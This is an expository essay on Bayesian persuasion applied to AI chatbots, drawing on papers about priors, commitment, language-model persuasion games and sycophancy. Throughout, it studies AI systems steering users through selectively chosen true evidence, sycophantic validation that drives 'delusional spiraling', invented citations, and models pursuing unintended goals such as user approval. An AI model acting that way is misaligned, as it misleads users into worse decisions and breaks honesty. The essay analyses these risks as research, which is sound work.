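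Under a common prior, the politician could not have gained from any study. Alonso and Câmara show that the example is typical. If the receiver's action depends only on the expected value of the state, there are at least three states, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with the action, then the sender gains for almost every pair of priors. This holds even if their interests are directly opposed. A sender who always wants a higher action gains if some belief would raise the action and he thinks that belief is more likely to arise than the receiver does. But with only two states, a sender whose payoff is concave in the action gains only if the receiver is more pessimistic than he is.

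If the politician's probabilities are accurate, the study makes an overoptimistic bureaucrat more overoptimistic on average. Kartik and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because with three or more states it requires messages that can be ranked from bad news to good news, and the message "not 1.5" groups the worst state with the best. An analyst could reasonably call this study manipulative, since the politician designed it around the bureaucrat's error. But the size of the average shift would be poor evidence of manipulation, because the shift is 0.1 here and 0.2 under full disclosure to the mistaken judge.

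### Priors with the wrong structure, and priors the sender doesn't know

A prior can give the right probability for each question and still be wrong about how the answers are related. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) gives an example in which a company cares only whether a project is profitable, and the consultant it hires cares only whether the project is sustainable. The company correctly puts the probability of profitability at 30% and of sustainability at 35%, but it treats the two as unrelated. It therefore multiplies the two figures and puts the probability that the project is both at 10.5%. The true probability is 15%, because profitability and sustainability tend to go together.

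The consultant advises the company to continue with every sustainable project. To make this advice believable, the consultant also has to recommend some projects that are profitable but unsustainable. If the company understood how profitability and sustainability are connected, recommending 33% of these would be enough. The naive company thinks its interests conflict with the consultant's more often than they do, so the consultant has to recommend 72% of them. The company's decisions are then right 76% of the time instead of 70%. Senkov and Kerman show that the mistake helps the receiver only when it makes agreement with the sender look less likely than it is. The opposite mistake makes the receiver easier to persuade and leaves it worse off.

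A survey that asked about profit and sustainability separately would reveal no error in this company's prior. But the company's average belief in profitability still falls from 0.30 to about 0.287, because the consultant makes recommendations less often than the company expects. Checking each belief separately against the true frequency therefore doesn't guarantee an average shift of zero.

The sender may not know the receiver's prior. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who prepares for whichever possible prior would be worst for him. With two states, this is the prior least favorable to his case. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge's prior is 0.3, but the prosecutor knows only that her prior is at least 0.2. To be safe, he sends *g* for 1/4 of the innocent defendants instead of 3/7. The judge then convicts 47.5% of defendants instead of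 60%, and her verdicts are right 82.5% of the time instead of 70%.

With many states, the worst prior depends on the rule the sender picks, so he hedges by trying to induce the action he wants in more states, but with a lower probability in each. Kosterina finds that a receiver always prefers a sender who is unsure of her prior to one who knows it exactly, although making an unsure sender less sure can hurt both of them. If there are degrees of guilt, a prosecutor's hedging can also lead a judge to sometimes convict completely innocent people, whom she would always have acquitted if the prosecutor had known and shared her prior.

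A sender who meets the same person repeatedly can learn what she believes. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, consider a language-model platform that charges by the token and wants a business user to carry on whether or not the model can solve the request. The platform picks a signaling rule under which users with a prior above some cutoff would carry on and users below it would stop. The user's choice shows which side of the cutoff her prior is on, so the platform can narrow the range each round. Over $T$ rounds, the platform's average loss from not having known the prior shrinks at a rate of $\log^2 T / T$, even if the user sometimes acts deceptively, so any protection users got from the platform's ignorance disappears quickly. However, Li and Lin assume that the user's belief has already settled, but repeated conversations may change the belief that the platform is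 trying to learn.

### Twenty small changes or one large one

Each posterior is the prior for the next conversation on the same subject. Suppose a chatbot user's belief in some claim rises by 0.02 in each of 20 conversations, from 0.30 to 0.70. The effect measured from the first prior is 0.40, but a researcher who resets the baseline before each conversation will report 20 effects of 0.02, each probably too small to matter.

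Adding up the reported effects afterwards works for absolute distance but not for squared distance. The 20 squared changes sum to 0.008, while the square of the whole change is 0.16, 20 times as much. Counting changed actions does not help either. If the user acts once the belief reaches 0.5, only the tenth conversation is counted as having an effect.

The factor of 20 suggests a steady drift. By a Bayesian's own prior, successive changes are uncorrelated, so the square of the total change should equal the sum of the squared changes on average, not greatly exceed it. As with the judge, the drift could be correcting a prior that started out wrong, so the researcher also has to ask whether it leads toward the truth.

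Changes this small are hard to detect individually because random errors in people's reports can easily hide them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes data on people who repeatedly reported beliefs while working with an AI system, and finds that a large share of the reports did not change at all while a smaller set changed more strongly. An average change of 0.02 might therefore mean that one person in ten moved by 0.2 and the rest did not move. Comparing each person's later answers with their first would distinguish this from a slight shift in everyone.

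### Priors that AI output helped to form

A baseline measured too late can miss influence entirely. Senkov and Kerman observe in a footnote that a sender who could alter the receiver's prior for free before communicating would do so, making the states in which their interests conflict seem as unlikely as possible. In the trial, raising the judge's prior from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the highest possible conviction rate from 20% to 60%. Raising it to 0.5 would make any investigation unnecessary, so the measured gain from persuasion would be zero.

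For AI systems, the earlier influence could come from previous conversations or from AI-written text that the person read elsewhere. The prior still shows what she would have believed without this conversation, but no longer what she would have believed without AI.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the problem compounds because language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. In their formal model, many users and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. Each user combines her own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, which the AI has built from all the users' estimates. She treats the AI as an independent source even though its estimate already contains her own, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on.

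Whether this matters depends on trust. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's, and $N-1$ the number of users. Each time around the loop, old confidence is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so errors in the first few measurements eventually outweigh all later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on a false value with certainty. With 100 users, weights above 0.1 in both directions are enough. They caution that the product doesn't automatically exceed 1 with millions of users, because people tend to give less weight to a larger crowd.

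The model also contains a clean baseline, the belief each user would form from her own measurements alone. Nobody can observe this belief in real life. A researcher who compared each belief with the one before it would see people making reasonable adjustments toward a source they trust.

The evidence that this is happening is much weaker than the mathematics. Qiu and colleagues first used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized the group's views, and on all four topics their opinions converged near one extreme. But language models are doubtful stand-ins for people in this kind of simulation. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who read Reddit comments. None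 of the models faithfully reproduced people's belief changes when it started from a stance it had generated itself. The lock-in simulation began with real opinions, but every later round started from generated ones. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also finds that models change their beliefs more than people do, which would exaggerate convergence.

Qiu and colleagues then studied WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety pointed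 to a decline after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

These data show what people wrote about, not what they believed. A change at a version switch could also occur because users write differently to a different model, without any loop through its training data. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 chatbot users and found that their ways of writing to the model settled early, with some patterns forming in response to new versions. Findings from WildChat also may not apply to the average chatbot user, because WildChat's users differ from those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026).

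Later experiments test parts of the loop. On the model's side, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) finds that training a model on its own outputs usually preserves or weakens a trait. Traits grew reliably only when preference training continued from one round to the next without restarting. On the human side, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which contact with AI amplified small biases in people's judgment, but also preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarized in networks that mix people and AI. The lock-in hypothesis is best read as a demonstration that a feedback loop could corrupt everyone's priors at once, though no one has yet shown that this has happened.

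### Choosing a start date

One reply is that outside influences have always shaped priors, so AI's part in forming beliefs does not make the prior any less usable than it was before. Any baseline needs a start date, and a judge's prior of 0.3 already reflects law school, earlier trials and newspapers. Nobody requires the judge's prior to be free of what the newspapers reported.

The date at which the prior is measured determines who gets credit or blame for a person's beliefs. Any earlier influence counts as part of the person's own view, which favors a sender who acted early. A prior measured just before a conversation is suitable for judging what that conversation did. To judge whether a year of daily use of an AI system changed someone's politics, the analyst needs a belief recorded before the year began.

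Moving the date back also creates problems. People change for many reasons over a year, so the analyst must again estimate natural shifts. An early baseline also treats everything the person has learned since as a departure from her real views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an assistant that makes a similar mistake. It stays closely aligned with the preferences it learned from a user in the past, she comes to trust and rely on it, and its influence then holds her to those old preferences. If an analyst compared her current views with her earliest ones, the assistant would appear to have hardly influenced her.

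Even a prior measured very early may not show what people would believe without AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether an AI-free human baseline still exists. People who never use a chatbot still read chatbot-written text and talk to friends who use chatbots, so comparing users with non-users misses any influence that has reached both groups. People who grew up with these systems also have no earlier beliefs to use as a baseline.

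## Whether an AI system fits the role of the sender

The prosecutor wants convictions, commits to the design of his investigation before he knows what he will find, and cannot hide that design from the judge. It is less clear who or what fills this role when someone consults a chatbot. The developer has commercial interests, the model may have picked up goals in training that nobody intended, and users see the replies but not the process that selects them.

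### The developer or the model

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends the persuasion model to conversations with AI systems and mostly treats the developers as the senders. Each developer has its own payoff and commits to a "conversation rule", which specifies how its model continues any conversation. In one example, a doctor consults a medical model sponsored by a drug company that wants her to prescribe its products. The developer corresponds to the prosecutor, and the model to the investigation he designs.

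Suppose the sponsor's drug is the better choice for 30% of patients, and the doctor prescribes it whenever it seems at least 50% likely to be better. These numbers match the courtroom example, so the developer can get the drug prescribed to 60% of patients even if the doctor knows exactly how the model behaves. None of the model's statements has to be false. It can cite a real favorable study for some patients and a real unfavorable one for others, and the influence comes entirely from the rule for choosing which study to cite. The framework is best at capturing this part of AI influence, in which a source steers informed, rational people with true statements alone.

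Collina and colleagues note that the sender could also be the model itself. A developer may try to give the model the same payoff as the user and fail, leaving it with a payoff that resembles a random draw around the intended one. To calculate the sender's gain, an analyst has to decide whose payoff to use. For example, the platform in Li and Lin's model earns money when a user continues, while a model trained on user ratings might pursue approval even when that costs the developer money. Belief movement, changed decisions and the 60% limit don't depend on that choice.

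With several senders, the doctor may be much better off. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted combination of the AI systems' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff. In the drug example, companies take sales from each other, so averaging their payoffs cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's interest in good treatment. If a perfectly aligned model could have led her to the best treatment, she also finds it in every equilibrium of the competition between the biased models. But this requires her to know every model's conversation rule and respond optimally.

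### Whether fixed weights are a commitment

In Collina and colleagues' model, the commitment represents fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and any instructions the language model receives together determine the probability of each reply to each input. These probabilities formally make up a signaling rule, which the developer settled before the user asked the question.

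*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls it credible if others believe it will hold. Frozen weights bind a developer only until it releases the next version or edits the model's hidden instructions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitments made through computer code can fail when others cannot fully inspect the code or when its owner can change it afterward. Most commercial chatbots have both problems. Publishing the weights helps only partly, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how often a model will leave out an unfavorable study.

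A fixed rule also may not be the one a committed sender would choose. A prosecutor who announces *g* for every defendant follows a fixed rule, but a judge who knows the rule learns nothing and acquits everyone. A committed prosecutor limits *g* to 3/7 of innocent defendants only because the judge would acquit despite *g* if he used it more often. A model learns the same restraint in training only if the people or models it practices on respond to its rule as a whole. If they respond to each message separately, training rewards whatever message works best regardless of the facts, which is how a sender without commitment behaves.

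### How users could learn the rule

A developer can publish a policy that its model should give balanced answers or ignore sponsors. This excludes some signaling rules, but to apply Bayes' rule, users need the probability of the message in each state. If the prosecutor's investigation returns *g* for 3/7 of innocent defendants, the judge's posterior is 0.5, and if it returns *g* for 1/7 of them, her posterior is 0.75. If she knew only that a policy promised a "fair investigation", she could not work out which posterior was correct. A published policy also describes the behavior the developer intends, which training may not have achieved.

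Users could instead learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who infers the rule from repeated interactions. It gives an upper bound on the sender's loss relative to facing a receiver who already knows the rule. The bound grows with the number of possible messages and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct.

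The trial example shows why the sender loses when the receiver is uncertain about his rule. Suppose the judge looks up 100 past cases with message *g* and trusts the message only if at least half of those defendants turned out to be guilty. Under the prosecutor's best rule, the true share is exactly half, so by chance the record falls below half about 46% of the time, and she then acquits everyone. To reduce this risk to 5%, he has to make *g* more informative, so that about 58% of the defendants it points to are guilty. This lowers the conviction rate, when she does trust him, from 60% to about 52%.

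Chatbot users are in a worse position than this judge. A chatbot can produce an enormous number of different messages, users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and a new version can make their past experience obsolete.

Concern for reputation could make a sender keep its commitment. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls commitment the most controversial assumption in the field and gives the usual defense, that a sender who deals with a long sequence of receivers has to protect its credibility. But if the receivers cannot pass on what they learned, the sender can claim one rule and use another. A chatbot developer has many users who can compare the answers they get, and outside testers can ask the same question thousands of times. These comparisons are less useful if the model adapts its answers to each person, because one user's experience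 then reflects a different rule from the one another user faces.

### What a sender can achieve without commitment

Little's result that a rational receiver learns nothing from an uncommitted sender applies when the sender can say anything without penalty. The sender can do much better with evidence that the receiver can check. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) split the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver sees how the sender gathers information, the sender discloses all of it, and he cannot fabricate any. They drop the first two and keep the third. Their sender runs tests privately and shows the receiver whichever results he likes, and she doesn't know how many tests he ran.

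They prove that some equilibrium still gives the sender his full-commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing action". This is an action that would be best for her under some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to the actions she takes in the full-commitment solution. The receiver always has such an action when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as with the prosecutor.

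For example, suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run one test or two, and only he knows which. His test always returns *g* for a guilty defendant and returns *g* for 32% of innocent ones. He runs it as often as he can and shows the judge a *g* if he gets one. With the second attempts, 43% of innocent defendants get a *g*, the same 3/7 as before. If the judge assumed he had run only one test, a *g* would raise her belief in guilt to 0.57, but she allows for a second test that he may have hidden, so her belief rises only to 0.5. She convicts 60% of defendants, as she would have if he had been committed.

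The first condition matters here because the prosecutor cannot reach 60% if there is any chance that he could not run a test. Silence must then lead to acquittal, since he would otherwise hide every *i* by staying silent. But some of the defendants he could not test are guilty, and the best rule would have convicted every guilty defendant.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a less favorable result for a sender who runs one public test and can then secretly run more. In one of their examples, the sender's payoff is 0 if the receiver's belief in a good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 above that. With a prior of 0.2, a committed sender would bring the receiver's belief to exactly 1/3 as often as possible. Without commitment, the sender is tempted to run a further, conclusive test and reveal the result only if it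 is good. The receiver knows this, so if she hears nothing more, her belief drops below 1/3. If she is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, he gets less than his full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. This problem does not arise in the trial, because the prosecutor has nothing further to gain once the judge is willing to convict.

The two papers differ partly in what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows any belief, even one that contradicts the evidence, while Dai and colleagues require beliefs that fit it. In both papers, the sender doesn't have to make a promise, but the receiver still has to correctly anticipate how he picks his results.

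A chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources resembles Arieli and Stewart's sender. The user can open the links but can't see what the system read but left out. When the chatbot makes unsupported claims, it is closer to a sender who can say anything, whether or not it is true. An invented citation violates the only part of the commitment assumption that the theorem keeps.

### Language models in persuasion games

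In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both prosecutor and judge, with the prior of 0.3 written into the game. A search procedure repeatedly revised both models' prompts. To imitate commitment, the researchers copied the parts of the prosecutor's prompt that shaped its messages into the judge's prompt. In this version, the prosecutor describes existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. It can also call an innocent defendant guilty, so the game doesn't isolate persuasion by true statements.

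After about ten rounds of revision, neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. Removing the imitation of commitment did little to change how often the prosecutor lied. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play creates a reputation that replaces commitment, but the judge model may also have made little use of the rule in the first place.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* covers more models. The researchers took 475 test cases from collections of human arguments and had one model, the sender, argue for a claim while another reported its stance on a seven-point scale. The sender wrote one message in the static version, and the dynamic version had three rounds. The table shows the average movement toward the claim for several pairings.

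| Sender | Receiver | Static gain | Dynamic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

The strongest senders, all now several generations old, gained the most. Size alone explains less than the researchers suggest, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely beat the 8-billion-parameter version. The receiver mattered at least as much as the sender. Before any training in persuasion, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.21 points with a single message when Mistral-7B was the receiver, five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained when Llama-3.1-8B was the receiver. Reinforcement learning against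 the Llama receiver raised the small model's gain in the three-round dynamic setting from 0.21 to 0.38, and also improved its results with the other two receivers. Gains may be higher in the dynamic setting because the sender adapts to the replies, as the researchers argue, but three rounds also give it more room for arguments.

The researchers found the prior by sampling the receiver model's answers and using the frequencies as its confidence in the claim. They expected influence to peak at intermediate priors, much as the prosecutor's possible gain rises with the judge's prior and disappears at 0.5. Instead, they found larger gains at "medium to high" priors. This fits the rising part of the prediction, but the sender should gain little when the receiver already favors the claim.

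Some of the gains are also larger than the theory allows. If the seven stances cover roughly equal ranges of belief, the sender's payoff rises in one-point steps as the receiver's belief shifts, and its concave closure is never more than one point above it. A sender can therefore gain at most one point on average from a Bayesian receiver with an accurate prior, over any number of rounds. DeepSeek-R1's dynamic gains exceed this limit with all three receivers. Either the arguments corrected mistaken priors, or the stances don't map evenly onto beliefs, or the receivers were responding to something other than information.

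He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, replace advance commitment with a statement in the conversation. The persuader might tell a buyer that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the persuader is a liar and a 20% chance that it will answer honestly. The receiver model can then apply Bayes' rule to the sales pitch. They tested this on 100 scenarios. In one version they generated priors for each scenario and showed them to both models, and in the other they stated no priors, so the models had to infer them.

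With stated priors, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 98% of the time when it spelled out the calculation and 83% when it made the same case in everyday language. Ordinary persuasion succeeded 58% of the time, and a version with stronger rhetoric 56%. With inferred priors, the success rates were closer together, at 87% for the spelled-out calculation, 96% for everyday language, 84% for ordinary persuasion and 86% for the version with stronger rhetoric.

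A further test suggests that much of the benefit of the calculations came from their appearance. When the receiver model had been told about Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, irrelevant ones 75%, and incorrect ones 56%. A sender can also state a rule and not follow it. If the prosecutor claimed to use his best rule but sent *g* for every defendant, a judge who believed him would convict all 100, of whom 30 are guilty.

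*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) lets the sender choose the prior as well. The sender first picks a "framing", such as an advertising slogan, which doesn't depend on the state but affects what the receiver believes before seeing any evidence. The sender then adds an ordinary signaling rule, such as a rule for which products to discount. If a researcher measures the prior after the receiver has seen the slogan, the baseline already includes the slogan's influence, so the measurement misses it.

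They also show that changing the framing under a fixed signaling rule can have abrupt effects. If the judge's prior fell from 0.30 to 0.29 while the prosecutor kept the same rule, message *g* would raise her belief in guilt to just below 0.5, and the conviction rate would drop from 60% to zero. If he could adjust the rule, the conviction rate would drop by only a percentage point or two.

To estimate the priors that a framing produces, Dütting and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each, what a certain type of customer would believe about a clothing line after reading a real company's slogan and product description. They also had 55 people judge which of two product types such a customer would think more likely, and converted these choices into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones, and Claude's put the product types in the same order as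 the human ones did. The researchers then relied on GPT-5.2 to estimate customers' beliefs when searching for better slogans.

### What simulated receivers leave open

All four studies measured persuasion by changes in the beliefs or decisions of models. People took part in three of them, but as judges of the material. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, 45 people checked whether the receiver model's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable. In a study by He and colleagues, 25 AI researchers compared messages side by side and preferred the Bayesian ones 63% of the time, but a person can find one message more persuasive than another without changing their mind.

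Simulated receivers also differ from one another, even under identical instructions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked for verdicts. When told to follow Bayes' rule and shown the evidence most favorable to the defense first, GPT-5 convicted 22% of defendants after the first round and Claude Sonnet 4 convicted 45%. All six models were also sensitive to the order of the evidence, which a Bayesian would not be. People may be too, but a simulation can't establish that they are in the same way or to the same degree.

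These games can show that a model can find a persuasive strategy, and they let researchers compare strategies cheaply against a fixed receiver. But they leave open how far a person's belief would move, whether people infer a sender's rule from its messages, and whether a strategy that works on Mistral-7B works on other receivers. He and colleagues add that small models tend to accept whatever they are offered, a form of sycophancy that inflates success rates regardless of the quality of the argument. Estimating the effect on people requires trials with people as the receivers.

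## When people misjudge how the messages were chosen

A judge who knows the prosecutor's signaling rule can account for how he selects evidence. Chatbot users mostly have to guess the rule, and a user who guesses wrong can be misled even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Her prior is still what she would have believed without the chatbot, but movement away from it no longer shows that she learned anything.

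### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says. Researchers have modeled it as a fault in how the chatbot picks its evidence, so none of the evidence has to be false.

In the model, a user has a prior $p(h)$ over several hypotheses. The chatbot adopts one of them, $h^*$, and draws evidence $d$ from $p(d|h^*)$, the distribution that would hold if $h^*$ were true. An unbiased source would draw evidence from the real-world distribution. The user believes the chatbot is unbiased and updates accordingly.

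Suppose users voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that across users $h^*$ follows the prior. The average posterior is then

$$\sum_{h^*} p(h^*) \sum_d p(d|h^*)\, p(h|d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h|d) = p(h)$$

The first step holds because each piece of evidence arrives exactly as often as the users expected, and the second step is ordinary Bayes plausibility. The calculation doesn't use the true state of the world.

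Individual users do move, however. Among those whose chatbot works from $h^*$, the average belief in $h^*$ after one piece of evidence is

$$\sum_d p(d|h^*)\, p(h^*|d) = p(h^*) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(h^*|d)]}{p(h^*)}$$

This is higher than the prior whenever the evidence moves beliefs at all. Francetich and Kreps show that a Bayesian's belief in the truth rises on average, and the same result applies here with the user's own hypothesis in place of the truth.

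For example, suppose users give a claim a probability of 0.3, and supporting evidence appears 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One supporting message raises a user's belief to 0.39, and one opposing message lowers it to 0.22. After one message, the average belief is 0.32 among the 30% of users whose chatbot treats the claim as true and 0.29 among the other 70%, so the overall average is still 0.3. After several hundred messages, nearly all of the 30% are certain the claim is true, and nearly all of the 70% are certain it is false.

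A real chatbot would probably respond to what the user thinks now, not to what she thought at the start. If it redraws $h^*$ from her current belief $p_t$ each round, the first calculation applies with $p_t$ in place of the prior, so her expected next belief is always $p_t$. More evidence keeps moving any belief between 0 and 1, so she eventually approaches certainty that the claim is true or that it is false. Let $q$ be the share of users who end up certain that it is true. Their final average belief is $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$. The average never moves from the probability users gave the claim at the start, so $q$ must equal that probability, 0.3, even if the claim is false.

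The exact balance depends on users voicing hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If they instead voiced whichever hypothesis seemed more likely, all the users in the example would first argue against the claim, and their average belief would fall from 0.30 to 0.29 after one message. This systematic drift would violate Bayes plausibility.

### What calibration detects

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with silence and with full disclosure. It assumes that 30% of such claims are true, so the users' priors are accurate, and that a user acts on a claim if she thinks it at least 50% likely.

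| Source | Average belief | Mean squared movement | Share of "certain" claims that are true | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | – | 70% |
| Sycophantic chatbot, after a long conversation | 0.3 | 0.21 | 30% | 58% |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.21 | 100% | 100% |

Users' average belief and the amount their beliefs move are the same with the sycophantic chatbot as with a completely honest one. Augenblick and Rabin's test would not detect a problem, because the users' beliefs move exactly as much as their growing certainty requires. A regression that checks whether a person's current belief predicts its next change would not detect one either.

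The fault does show up in calibration, the agreement between a stated probability and how often such beliefs turn out true. Users who are certain that a claim is true are right only 30% of the time, because the chatbot's messages didn't depend on whether it was true. They make worse decisions than if they had never asked. The theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't apply here, because it assumes that users know the signaling rule.

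To check calibration, a researcher needs many claims whose answers are known. With only one claim, the researcher can check whether users' average belief in the right answer rises. Here it doesn't, no matter how far individual users move. Calibration alone doesn't show that someone has learned anything, because a user who ignored the chatbot and stayed at 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated.

### The number-rule experiment

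The researchers tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants try to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule in this experiment was "even numbers". A natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". Every example that fits this guess also fits the true rule, so someone who sees only such examples will never find out that the guess is too narrow.

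An AI agent supplied further sequences over three rounds. The experiment had five conditions, including an unmodified GPT model, a model instructed to confirm the participant's guess, a model instructed to disconfirm it, and random sequences that obeyed the true rule.

With random sequences, 29.5% of participants discovered the rule. With the unmodified chatbot, only 5.9% did, which was statistically equivalent to the result with the deliberately confirming one. Participants also rated their confidence, and between the first and third rounds the average rating changed as follows:

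- Confirming model: up 9.5 points
- Unmodified model: up 5.4 points
- Disconfirming model: down 20.6 points
- Random sequences: down 56.8 points

The difference between the confirming and unmodified models was not statistically significant. The confirming model raised confidence by 10.5 points among participants who never found the rule.

The size of the chatbot's effect depends heavily on the baseline. The unmodified chatbot's effect was 5.4 points when measured from participants' starting confidence, but 62 points when measured against what unbiased examples would have done. Most of the harm came from people keeping confidence they should have lost, which a comparison with the prior barely measures.

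The puzzle suits the prediction unusually well. If the true rule had been narrower than people's guesses, some examples that fit their guesses would have broken the rule and shown that the guesses were wrong. The stakes were also low, and nobody had a political or personal attachment to a number rule. The researchers point out that strong existing beliefs might be harder to shift, but that chatbots may also be more agreeable on sensitive subjects.

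### Simulated users who know about sycophancy

Another group of researchers used simulations to study "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian who starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. A parameter $\pi$ sets how often the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it chooses the reply that best validates the user's view. At $\pi = 0$, it reports randomly chosen facts.

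A naive user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. An informed user understands how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know $\pi$. She therefore starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates her beliefs about $\pi$ and the hypothesis together. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot could invent evidence or only select true evidence. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting and counted the "catastrophic" ones, where the user ended up extremely confident in the false hypothesis.

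| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent evidence | Catastrophic spirals become more common as $\pi$ rises | Much rarer, but significantly above the $\pi = 0$ rate for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
| Strictly factual chatbot | Rarer than with invention, but still significantly above the $\pi = 0$ rate at $\pi = 0.1$ | Rarer than for naive users, but significantly above the $\pi = 0$ rate from $\pi = 0.2$ upward |

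True statements can mislead the naive user. In this example, the earlier claim with a prior of 0.3 is false. Before each reply, the chatbot looks up two independent findings and reports one, choosing a finding that supports the claim if there is one. Each finding supports the claim with probability 0.4, so the chatbot can report a supporting finding 64% of the time. In 25 replies, the user will typically hear 16 supporting findings and 9 opposing ones. If she thinks the chatbot picked them at random, her belief rises to 0.88. If it really had picked at random, she would typically hear 10 supporting findings and 15 opposing ones, and her belief would fall to 0.05.

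A user who knew the exact selection rule would do better still. She would treat each supporting reply as weak evidence and each opposing reply as strong evidence, because an opposing reply means that both findings went against the claim. The same 16 supporting and 9 opposing replies would lower her belief to 0.02. All of the damage in this example comes from misjudging the selection.

Informed users in the simulation don't have this exact knowledge. They have to work out from the same replies both whether they are right and whether the chatbot is flattering them, and flattery can look very similar to impartial support for a true claim. In the example, a sycophantic chatbot supports a false claim 64% of the time, while an impartial chatbot supports a true one 60% of the time. Telling these rates apart would take hundreds of replies. The user could find out sooner by arguing the opposite side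 and seeing whether the evidence changed, but someone who is becoming convinced has less and less reason to try.

On average, the simulated informed users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. When $\pi$ was high, they discounted its replies and their beliefs stayed near 0.5, while at low $\pi$ they took the replies seriously and mostly moved toward the truth. The catastrophic cases were exceptions to these averages, in which a moderately sycophantic chatbot seemed reliable enough to believe. Spirals declined at high values of $\pi$ because users discounted the replies. For informed users, strictly factual chatbots caused more spirals than chatbots that invented facts, and the researchers suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

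The simulations show that a user can spiral without being irrational. The simulated rates can't tell us how often real conversations spiral, because they depend on $\pi$ and the strength of each piece of evidence, and they assume a user who calculates perfectly.

### Real chatbots and real warnings

Current chatbots differ greatly in how far they follow the user's opinion. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 claims, using prompts that expressed belief or doubt but added no evidence. They estimated how much the support expressed in the reply changed with the user's apparent view, measuring both in log-odds. A score of 20 means the model's position moves a fifth as far as the user's.

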